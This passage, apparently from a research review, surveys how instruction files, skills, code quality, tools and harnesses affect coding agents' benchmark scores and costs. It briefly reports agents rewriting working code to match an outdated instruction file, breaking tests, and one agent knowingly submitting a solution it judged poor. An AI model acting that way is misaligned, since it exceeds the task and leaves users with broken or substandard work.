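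The largest gain is more convincing, because the logs show how it came about. A skill for Viper, a library that loads program settings, raised the score by 17.7 points. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill, but in half of the runs without it they wrote their own, less reliable loader. Another skill got Codex with a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to install missing test software, which it otherwise did in only four tasks out of ten, and raised its score by 41 points. The other three combinations of agent and model nearly always installed the software anyway, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit. A skill like this one becomes unnecessary as agents improve, unlike the access policy, which no agent could have guessed.

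Skills can also add requirements that conflict with the task. One task asked for four workflow files in a folder called ci, and the agent passed all 16 checks without a skill. When given a skill for that kind of file, the agent copied its template, including a different file location in the first line. It then failed 14 of the 16 checks because the files weren't where the task had asked for them.

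In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) studied skills tailored to a single repository. They turned merged pull requests from three Kotlin projects into tasks and improved the skills with GEPA, a program that runs an agent and rewrites the skill based on the agent's logs. They then compared runs with and without the skills on tasks that GEPA hadn't used. The skills averaged 54.9 on a scale where 50 means no difference. Claude Code solved 51 of 69 tasks with the skills and 43 without them.

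This gain of 4.9 points could still be luck, because an agent's results vary so much between runs. With 20 to 26 test tasks per repository, the run with the skill would have to do better on four out of every five tasks where the two runs differed before chance became an unlikely explanation, and none of the three did. A second optimiser, SkillOpt, gained 0.1 points.

Kozyrev and colleagues therefore asked a maintainer of one project, koog, to read the skills. The maintainer singled out an entry explaining that adding a new module means changing three files, a requirement nobody had written down before. Much of the rest was general advice that "the agent should know by itself". On two open issues, Claude Code took 15 and 20 minutes without a skill and 6 to 8 minutes with one, at lower cost. The maintainer found the solutions similar in quality. There was only one run per condition, but the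 direction of the difference matches the timings from Lulla and colleagues.

### When the file is out of date

Information that isn't in the code is valuable, but an agent can't easily check it. For example, a team might switch its progress messages from Python's print function to a logging system but leave the line "Use print() for progress messages" in its CLAUDE.md. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects with conflicts like this and asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

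A wrong line in an instruction file can do more damage than a useless one. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs, and in 20 runs it rewrote the code to match the file. The project's own tests failed after 17 of those rewrites.

Xu and Wu corrected most of this with one sentence in the user's own instruction file. It told agents to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting. But in all 40 projects, the documentation was the outdated source. A team halfway through a change of convention might document the new rule first and update the code later. An agent following the same instruction would then keep writing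 old-style code. Reporting the disagreement is useful in both cases because a person can then decide which source is right.

It's unclear how common outdated entries are. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) followed 44,732 references to file paths in instruction files and found that at least one went out of date in 12% of projects. Developers or their agents had fixed 61% of the outdated references, often in the same change that moved the code. But a path is easier to check automatically than a rule about print. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.8% of AI configuration files in company repositories had never changed after their first commit, though some of those files may still be accurate.

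Generated files can be out of date from the start. In an early version of their experiment, Kozyrev and colleagues gave the optimiser tasks from different points in a project's history. The resulting skill included an instruction to work out which of "two distinct repository shapes" the agent was in, but both were the same repository at different times.

### Tests passed and conventions followed

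Most of these experiments count a task as complete when the code passes its tests, but many instruction files are meant to make agents follow the project's practices. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether the code worked and whether agents followed those practices. For instance, the Jinja project requires a changelog entry with every code change. An agent in the study added a feature to Jinja that passed all 171 functional checks, but the agent left out the changelog entry, which the task description hadn't mentioned.

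Their tool, RepoNorm, extracts such rules from a repository's documents, code and history and gives them to the agent as short pages. They tested it with three inexpensive models on 121 tasks. Compliance with rules about tests, documentation, changelogs and style rose from 34% to 49% for DeepSeek, from 32% to 43% for Qwen and from 25% to 33% for Gemini. General documentation from another tool, CodeWiki, hardly changed compliance. The share of tasks passing all functional tests rose by 6 to 9 points with RepoNorm, but these increases weren't statistically significant.

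So an instruction file can be useful without affecting a benchmark's pass rate. If the rule about changelogs matters to the project, an agent that follows it saves a reviewer from sending the change back. But even with RepoNorm, the best model passed every functional test and followed every applicable rule on only 10 of the 121 tasks.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for longer-term effects in open-source repositories that had adopted coding agents as their first AI tool. Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in repositories without AI configuration files and by 27% in those with them. Development sped up in both groups. The researchers warn that the files may not have caused the difference in complexity, because teams that write down rules for agents may also be more careful in other ways.

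### Private knowledge

Companies' case reports describe documentation as much more useful than these experiments suggest. Spotify's agent needed a list of matching data fields, and OpenAI's needed written records of decisions made in chat. *Codified Context* (2026), a practitioner's account of work on a complex codebase, recommends a file of goals, technologies and conventions, and says even a basic one is enough to "dramatically improve agent output from day one". It also reports at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

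These accounts have no comparison groups, but they are compatible with the experiments. Spotify's list of fields, like the access policy, is information that an agent needs and can't work out from the code. Public benchmarks contain little of it, partly because a fair test can't require anything that the agent has no way of knowing, so researchers have to put the requirements in the task description. For CTXBench, a model rewrote each request as a detailed specification. When Gloaguen and colleagues did the same to SWE-bench tasks, pass rates rose by about 15 points. An employee who sends an agent a one-line chat request supplies far less detail, and an instruction file could make up some of the difference.

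Companies' files may still not be useful in general, because much of their content could repeat other documentation or give general advice, as the koog maintainer complained. None of the controlled tests described here measured pass rates in a company's private repository, so the evidence that private knowledge helps is limited to a few hand-made examples, the large gains from specialist skills and the companies' own accounts.

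A company could test its own files cheaply. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks, each run three times with the file and three times without it. At the 84 cents per run that Kozyrev and colleagues paid, 200 tasks would cost about $1,000. Finding enough tasks would be harder, since Kozyrev and colleagues got 119 usable tasks from 660 of koog's merged pull requests. At that rate, 200 tasks would take about 1,100 pull requests, which is fewer than OpenAI's team merged in five months.

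## Code structure and tool interfaces

Besides writing instruction files that describe the code, a company can tidy the code itself, as OpenAI's team did on Fridays, or give agents better tools for reading and editing it. Controlled tests suggest that tidier code makes agents' work slightly cheaper, but there is little evidence that capable agents complete more of it. The effects of new tools vary far more. One doubled a small model's pass rate, while another mostly raised costs.

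### The same program, clean and messy

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of repositories to separate the effect of clean code on agents from that of other good practices, since a team that keeps its code clean probably also writes better tests. The two versions in a pair do the same thing with the same dependencies, but one breaks many more of the rules in SonarQube, a program that scans code for faults such as duplicated logic. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube. They also chose the repositories and designed the tasks, and acknowledge that any bias in those choices would affect the results.

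For three pairs, agents degraded SonarSource's private code. They duplicated logic, folded small functions into large ones and added code that did nothing, discarding any round of changes that broke the tests. For the other three, agents cleaned up public projects by working through SonarQube's list of violations. The messier versions had roughly 4 to 45 times as many violations per thousand lines as the cleaner ones. But the clean-up lowered the complexity of the public projects' code by less than 10%.

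One of the 33 tasks is to label a timer with the stage at which a job launch failed. The description names no files or functions, so the agent has to find the code itself. Most tasks involve parts of the code where the two versions differ most, while six control tasks involve parts where they are identical. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times in each version, 660 runs in total.

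Agents passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the cleaner versions and 92.1% in the messier ones. In the cleaner versions, they used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and they returned 34% less often to files they had already edited.

The result for pass rates is weaker than it looks because the tasks were too easy to show much improvement. Agents already passed 92.1% of the tests in messy code, so clean code could add at most 7.9 points, which is a ceiling effect. The difference also varied between pairs, from 5.0 points in favour of the cleaner version to 6.5 points against it, so the study could have missed a real effect of a few points. Trivedi and Schmitt ran the same tasks with a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, which had plenty of room to improve. They left out its results because its pass rate was too low for a clear comparison of token use, and they don't report whether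 it did better in clean code.

The hidden tests covered only the behaviour each task required, so an agent could break another feature of the application and still get a full score. Trivedi and Schmitt also didn't scan the agents' code with SonarQube, so the experiment can't show whether agents keep a clean repository clean.

The token saving is also uncertain. When Claude Code repeated a task ten times in the same version, the highest token count was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Agents used fewer input tokens in the cleaner version on 16 of the 27 non-control tasks, and chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable 22% of the time. On the control tasks, where the relevant code was identical, agents used 3.8% more input tokens in the cleaner versions. The fall in repeat visits is more convincing because it appeared in all six pairs.

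Two tasks suggest when cleaning up code reduces the number of tokens agents use. In commons-bcel, a library for Java programs, the messier version had two functions of several hundred lines each, and the clean-up split both into short, named helpers. Agents could then search for the right helper by name, and they used 35% fewer input tokens, although the files were no shorter. In Genie, the job-launching service, the clean-up added helpers around the main launch code without changing that code. Agents had more places to look and used 8% more tokens.

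A separate check supports this. Trivedi and Schmitt tested whether differences in comments explained the saving by rerunning four of the pairs with the comments evened out. Three of the four then showed savings, so comments weren't the cause. Before the change, only one of the four had shown a saving, of 29%. The messier version in that pair was more than six times as complex per line as the cleaner one, by far the widest gap in the study. Untangling very complex code may therefore save a good deal, while clearing a list of minor violations saves little.

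### Healthy files and long files

A study by another vendor did find a difference in success. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easily people can understand a file. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates the score. The team asked models to refactor 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. Half of the programs were healthy (a score of 9 or more). The team counted a program as broken if it failed its tests after refactoring.

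Five medium-sized open models broke healthy programs less often than unhealthy ones, by 8.6 to 15.1 percentage points. A stronger model, Sonnet 4.5, broke 13.2% of the healthy programs and 16.0% of the unhealthy ones. Claude Code, using the same model, broke 3.8% and 5.2%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the tests of Sonnet and Claude Code covered only 1,000 programs because of the price. The margin of error for Sonnet runs from 7.1 points in favour of healthy code to 1.6 points against it, so healthy code could still help Sonnet nearly as much as it helped the open model that benefited least.

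Claude Code's failure rate was low partly because it made cautious edits. It often just renamed variables and adjusted formatting, and CodeHealth stayed the same in about two thirds of its successful attempts.

Unlike the SonarSource pairs, the healthy and unhealthy code came from different programs. A hard contest problem might lead to tangled code and also to a program that is easy to break however it is written. Contest entries also differ from code that companies maintain for years. CodeHealth predicted individual failures poorly. Simple models combining it with file length and a measure of how predictable the text was scored 0.54 to 0.57 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

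In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had a fixed team of agents review and correct 465 agent-written pull requests, once with each of three models. For pull requests of the same size, each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. The agents took more steps in unhealthy code but didn't find more to comment on.

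File length seems to explain much of this. The typical unhealthy file had 2,146 lines and the typical healthy one 128, and the association with CodeHealth disappeared once Gullstrand Heander and colleagues adjusted for length. They interpret this to mean that unhealthy code makes agents use more tokens because its files are longer. If so, a team that fixes small faults in a 2,000-line file without shortening it shouldn't expect to save many tokens. In the commons-bcel task, however, agents saved tokens even though the files hadn't shrunk.

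### Editing by name

Agents usually edit a file by quoting the passage to replace and supplying a new one. The edit fails if the quotation is slightly wrong or if the same passage occurs twice. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two tools that work with named parts of a program instead. One returns a whole function or class requested by name. The other replaces, deletes or adds to a named part, and rejects any edit that would leave the file with invalid syntax. In one repair to the web framework Django, an agent with ordinary tools took 21 steps to find the right function, and an agent with CODESTRUCT took two.

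These tools are part of the harness, so adding them doesn't change the repository. Kim and colleagues at Amazon tested them on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified measures the share of 500 real Python issues that an agent resolves, as judged by tests. CodeAssistBench scores an agent's help with 135 programming questions, many of which don't require a completed fix.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, ordinary tools | With CODESTRUCT | Change in cost | Gain on CodeAssistBench |
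|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | −20% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% | −12% | 0.8 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | −33% | 0.8 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | +41% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | −17% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | −38% | 0.8 points |

Most of the gains are small. GPT-5's gain of 1.2 points amounts to six issues out of 500, which ordinary variation between runs could produce, and a gain of 0.8 points on CodeAssistBench is a single task. The savings are larger, at 12% to 38% for five of the six models on SWE-bench Verified.

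GPT-5-nano is the exception because, with ordinary tools, it often finished without changing any code. In the logs, 233 of its 500 attempts ended this way, compared with only 36 with CODESTRUCT. Its total cost rose because it kept working where it had previously stopped, but the cost per resolved issue fell from about 42 cents to 28 cents. On CodeAssistBench, where a different harness ran the agents, the same model gained only 1.4 points. The large gain therefore came from removing one kind of failure and doesn't carry over to programming tasks in general.

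Changing only some of an agent's tools can make it perform worse. When Kim and colleagues removed the reading tool but kept the editing tool, Qwen3-32B resolved 8.2% of the issues, down from 14.8% with ordinary tools.

### Giving the agent a map

In *Repository Intelligence Graph*, Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai (2026) gave agents a map of the repository rather than changing how they edit. The map lists the parts of the repository that can be built, what each one depends on, which tests cover it and which outside packages it uses. A program produces the map from the project's build files without using a language model, so the same repository always gives the same map. The map averages about 5,000 tokens, and the agent receives it at the start.

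In the experiment, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each answered 30 questions about each of eight repositories, such as which components would be affected if a certain one failed to build. The experiment involved no changes to code. With the map, average accuracy rose from about 87% to 97%, an average relative gain of 12.2%, and the agents finished in 53.9% less time.

These results probably overstate how much the map helps. Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai wrote the questions to be answerable from the map, and the agent could look up the answers to the medium-difficulty ones directly. Seven of the eight repositories were artificial, and they had to make the maps for five of them by hand because their program handles only one build system. They didn't test their claim that an agent repairs code faster when it knows what depends on what, though it may well be true.

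Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, tested a related tool, CodeGraph, on actual repairs. CodeGraph lets an agent look up pieces of code and the links between them. They tried it with Claude Code and with three models in a simpler harness, on two benchmarks. None of the eight combinations showed savings larger than the variation they expected between runs, and four cost 8% to 28% more with CodeGraph. Pass rates mostly stayed about the same.

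Claude Code with CodeGraph reread code over 75% less often, but its cost rose by 8% on one benchmark and 12% on the other. Each CodeGraph query returned 8 to 17 times as much text as an ordinary search. Claude Code also stopped handing searches to a cheaper model and ran them on the expensive one. The drop in repeat visits that Trivedi and Schmitt found in cleaner code therefore doesn't guarantee a lower bill. Hu and colleagues cut costs by 8% to 42% in six of the eight combinations with seven written principles, such as reusing scripts instead of rewriting them.

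Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai supplied a short map once and asked about its contents, while CodeGraph added long answers throughout repairs that the agent could often complete without them.

### Shops built for agents

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compares interfaces outside programming, using four simulated online shops. Agents received 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a certain processor or buying a product. In the first condition, they used the shops' ordinary pages, clicking links and filling in forms. In the second, they sent requests to a programming interface, and each shop had its own commands and formats. In the third, they also used a programming interface, but all four shops accepted questions in plain language and answered in a shared format. In the fourth, they searched an index of all the shops' pages without visiting them.

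The main score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an agent misses correct offers or includes wrong ones. The average across four models was 0.67 with the ordinary pages and 0.75 to 0.77 with the alternatives. Agents used about 241,000 tokens per task with the ordinary pages and 47,000 to 140,000 with the alternatives. The average time fell from nearly five minutes to about one.

The gain in F1 came mainly from clearly specified searches and from purchases. For vague requests, such as a keyboard for working on the move, agents scored 0.63 with the ordinary pages and 0.59 to 0.66 with the alternative interfaces, so a better interface evidently doesn't help an agent work out what the customer wants.

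The conditions differed in more than the interface. The ordinary pages had a plain text search, while the alternatives all used a search engine that matches by meaning, so a shop might have got some of the improvement just by upgrading its search. Steiner and colleagues also used a separately designed agent for each condition. The reductions in time and tokens are easier to attribute to the interface, because an agent using the pages has to load each one, find the form, fill it in and read the result.

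### Cost and success

In several of these experiments, changing an agent's surroundings affected its efficiency more than its success. Claude Code used somewhat fewer tokens on cleaner code, but its pass rate didn't rise. With CODESTRUCT, GPT-5 solved six more issues and cost a fifth less to run. *webMCP* (2025) reports that page markup for agents cut token use by 68% with answers of about the same quality, though the markup's own designer ran the test. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents with an outdated instruction did extra work but still fixed the bug in nearly every run.

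Part of this pattern comes from how researchers measure cost and success. The cost of any run can go up or down, but a run that would have passed anyway can't show an improvement in success. When agents already pass nine tests out of ten, success has little room to improve, so any benefit will show up mostly in cost.

In both exceptions, the change got the agent past an obstacle that had often stopped it. GPT-5-nano had been failing to produce any edit, and agents without a map of the repository often misjudged which parts depended on which. Arman and Molybog's written access policy also got agents past such an obstacle. Where an agent would have succeeded anyway, a better environment or tool can only save effort, and CodeGraph shows that it may not even do that. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has yet tested it by predicting the outcome of a new experiment.

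### Whether weaker models gain more

Weaker models seem likely to benefit most from help. *Triage* (2026) proposes saving money on this basis by sending tasks in clean code to cheap models and tasks in messy code to the strongest ones. GPT-5-nano's result supports the idea, as does the contrast between the open models and Sonnet in CodeScene's study.

CODESTRUCT's other results don't fit this pattern. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B started out even weaker than GPT-5-nano and gained almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen3-Coder, one of the stronger models, gained 5 points. The two weaker Qwen models made far fewer editing errors with the new tools but still couldn't solve the problems. This is a floor effect, since a model that can't find the right repair fails with any tool. The models that gain most may be those in the middle, which can work out a repair but make errors when editing the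 code. In the pharmaceutical company's records, the middle agent of three also gained most from the experts' selection.

CodeGraph's results are also mixed. With it, the cheapest of the four agents, running Qwen 3.5 Plus, scored 5.3 points higher on one benchmark and 3.5 points lower on the other. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found that the strongest model they used had the smallest saving in the main study but the largest in a pilot.

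Which agent gained the most also depends on the measure. Of the three agents that received the repository map, Cursor started with the lowest accuracy and gained the most points, 11.7 compared with 9.6 for Claude Code and 7.9 for Codex. But Claude Code and Codex started at 89% accuracy, so they couldn't have gained more than 11 points. Cursor's errors fell by the smallest share, 65%, compared with 89% for Claude Code and 73% for Codex.

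The same reversal occurs in CodeScene's study. On healthy code, the best of the five open models had 31% fewer failures, but the worst had only 15% fewer. Claude Code had 27% fewer, close to the best open model, though so few of its attempts failed that the true figure could be anywhere from 59% fewer to 31% more. GPT-5-nano's gain is large by either measure, since CODESTRUCT eliminated about a quarter of its failures, compared with less than 4% of GPT-5's.

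The evidence supports the narrower claim that some weaker models gain a lot when a change removes a specific cause of their failures. Testing the general pattern properly would require running several models from one family on the same matched repositories, with tasks hard enough that even the strongest model fails about half of them. The SonarSource pairs are suitable for this, but the published results cover only one model.

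## Separating the model from its surroundings in test scores

Benchmarks usually come with their own files, so apart from the model, the main difference between two published scores is usually the harness. Evaluators who changed the harness but kept the model have seen scores differ by anywhere from zero to about 80 percentage points. An experiment with four conditions can show how much of a gain comes from the model and how much from its surroundings, but it doesn't always give a single answer.

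### One model, several harnesses

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues collected cases in which one model had two scores on the same benchmark. One case is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL. Switching Opus 4.5 from SEAL to Claude Code changed its score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of those six.

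| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% (before automatic tuning) | 77.0% (after it) |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72% to 75% (developer's own) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-agent) |

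The two 34-point gaps are less surprising given that SWE-agent is a harness for repairing code, while HAL Generalist has to handle many kinds of test. Different teams built the harnesses with different budgets, so it's hard to tell which feature caused the gaps. A paper arguing that harnesses matter is also likely to select cases where the harness made a difference.

To get cleaner evidence, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness couldn't shorten a long history or retry a failed tool call. The improved one could do both, and the full one also checked each step and could return the agent to an earlier state.

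| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, going from the minimal harness to the full one added 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models in any one harness were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much of the variance in scores as the model did. Much of that ratio follows from the study's design, because the researchers picked three models with nearly the same score on a public leaderboard and made the minimal harness deliberately poor. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength, and don't expect the ratio to be the same elsewhere.

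They also count six reversals in nine comparisons, where one model beat another in one harness but lost to it in a second. Six is the most that three models and three harnesses allow, but chance alone would produce 4.5 on average if the models were equally good. Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 in the improved harness by half a point, a difference of one task in one of the two runs. The harness's effect on the scores is much better established than its effect on the models' ranking.

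Small models can depend on the harness even more. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma that runs on a laptop. It scored 0.821 in their own harness, also called Mingbird, and 0.271 in the best of three others. In those three, the model stopped within two minutes in 53 of its 54 runs, although it had at least ninety minutes, and 31 of the runs scored zero. They built Mingbird for small local models, whereas the other three harnesses are for large cloud models.

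### ARC-AGI-3 with and without a memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. An agent scores well if it needs no more moves than people do. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested every model in the same simple harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and with summaries of long conversations. When its engineers turned on both retained reasoning and summaries,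 GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize responded that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder adds that the disagreement is about whether ARC Prize reached the models through an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. Even when every model is tested with the same harness, that harness can suit some models better than others.

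ARC Prize now runs two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November 2026, but only with the adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to an ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

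The choice of harness also changes which company is ahead. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, almost 9 points more than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. That table has one score per model and no column for the harness, so a reader who sees only the table would put OpenAI first.

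### Where the harness made little difference

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found no such gap. It measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that it predicts the agent will complete half the time. METR normally uses two harnesses of its own. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals, then the harness carries out the best one. Sceptics asked whether the vendors' products would do much better, so in February 2026 METR published a comparison of those products with its own harnesses on the same tasks.

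METR estimated the uncertainty by resampling its results many times and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you'd expect by chance. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that Codex was the worse harness, though this difference isn't statistically significant either. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result.

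Some possible reasons appear in the logs. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, noted that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. Both products are mainly for people who check in on the work, but nobody does that in METR's tests. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, could make both perform moderately better.

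Opus 4.5 with Claude Code gained 9.5 points over SEAL on SWE-bench Pro but showed no measurable gain over ReAct on METR's tasks. METR's comparison is more careful, because METR ran both conditions on one system with one token budget and checked the failures for technical faults. It also used a different reference harness and different tasks. ReAct may already have given Opus 4.5 everything it needed for those tasks, so that Claude Code's extra features didn't help.

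In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) also found small differences in success between harnesses. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. None of these gaps is clearly distinguishable from zero. They gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and the same four skills, which may have made the harnesses more alike than they are in ordinary use.

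Vats and Golev also found a much larger difference, in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models, even though the two took similar numbers of turns. Some of this gap may come from how the tokens were counted. With Qwen, Goose's total works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Harnesses normally resend the whole conversation with each call, and 750 tokens would hardly hold the instructions. Vats and Golev took Goose's figure from a single total that the program reports, and they mention accounting as one possible cause of the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands record tokens in the same way, and their use differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

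Large gaps in token use have also appeared in other tests. Vats and Golev cite the Terminal-Bench 2.0 developers, who ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses. The scores differed by 5.7 points, and the number of input tokens differed by a factor of 65.

Harnesses with the same pass rate can also fail differently. When Goose failed, the agent usually stopped without a solution. OpenHands more often submitted wrong work, and OpenCode was more likely than Goose to run out of time.

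### Why some rankings survive a change of harness

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how much a ranking depends on the harness. Their main data are nearly 30,000 runs by 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks, though most combinations are missing. They estimated reliability as the share of variation in scores (from 0 to 1) that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked.

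For complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For models alone it was between 0.148 and 0.841. In a ranking of models, any advantage that a model has only in certain harnesses counts as noise. With t tasks and h harnesses, the formula is

**reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × harness)/h + V(rest)/(t × h)]**

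where each V is a variance. V(model) is large when some models are better than others whatever the harness. V(model × harness) is large when different models do well in different harnesses. A harness that helps every model equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves their order unchanged.

Hardy and colleagues calculated how closely two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests whether they can use websites. A buyer could fairly safely assume that a ranking of models on CORE-Bench Hard would hold with another harness, but could not assume this for Online-Mind2Web. These estimates are rough because most of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the plausible range is almost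 0 to 0.577.

Agreement also depends on which models are compared. If they are all about equally good, V(model) is small, and changing the harness can easily change their ranking. This was true of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who chose closely matched models.

Adding more questions, the usual remedy for an unreliable test, doesn't help much here. As t grows, the two terms divided by t shrink towards zero, but V(model × harness)/h doesn't change. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of any model ranking by at most about 0.1. On Online-Mind2Web, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helps more and raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

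### Four runs instead of two

The same reasoning applies to a company that changes its model and its environment together. Suppose its agents passed 40% of a fixed set of tasks last year. The company then rebuilt its repository for agents and moved to a new model, and the agents now pass 68%. The two scores alone can't show where the 28-point gain came from.

The company needs two more scores, one for the old model in the new environment and one for the new model in the old environment. With invented numbers, the results might be these:

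| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 60% | 68% |

Comparing the scores within each column gives the effect of the model. The new model adds 60 − 40 = 20 points in the old environment and 68 − 55 = 13 points in the new one. Comparing the scores within each row gives the effect of the environment, which is 55 − 40 = 15 points with the old model and 68 − 60 = 8 points with the new one.

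The two changes together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. That sum is 20 + 15 = 35 points, but the actual gain is 28. The difference is called the interaction:

**68 − 60 − 55 + 40 = −7**

Each change also reduces the benefit of the other by this amount, since 13 − 20 = −7 and 8 − 15 = −7.

There are two ways to divide up the 28 points step by step. If the company changes the model first, the model gets 20 points and the environment 8. If it rebuilds the environment first, the environment gets 15 and the model 13. Averaging over the two orders gives

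- **model: (20 + 13) / 2 = 16.5 points**
- **environment: (15 + 8) / 2 = 11.5 points**

These add up to 28. Economists call this averaging rule the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it for sharing the gains from cooperation.

The average is a reasonable convention when someone needs one number for each cause, but there is no true split. If neither change makes any task harder, then out of every 100 tasks, the new environment alone fixes 15 and the new model alone fixes 20. Since both together fix only 28, there must be at least 7 tasks that either change would fix on its own. One of these might be a repair that failed because the agent couldn't find the login code. Either clearer folder names or a model that searches better would have been enough to fix it. Once the company has made both changes, the repair's success can't be attributed to one rather than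 the other.

Which of the four effects to use depends on the decision. Another company that is considering the new model but hasn't rebuilt its repository should look at the 20-point effect. One that has already rebuilt its repository should expect 13 points. A manager who would have bought the new model anyway and wants to know whether the rebuilding was worthwhile should use the 8-point effect.

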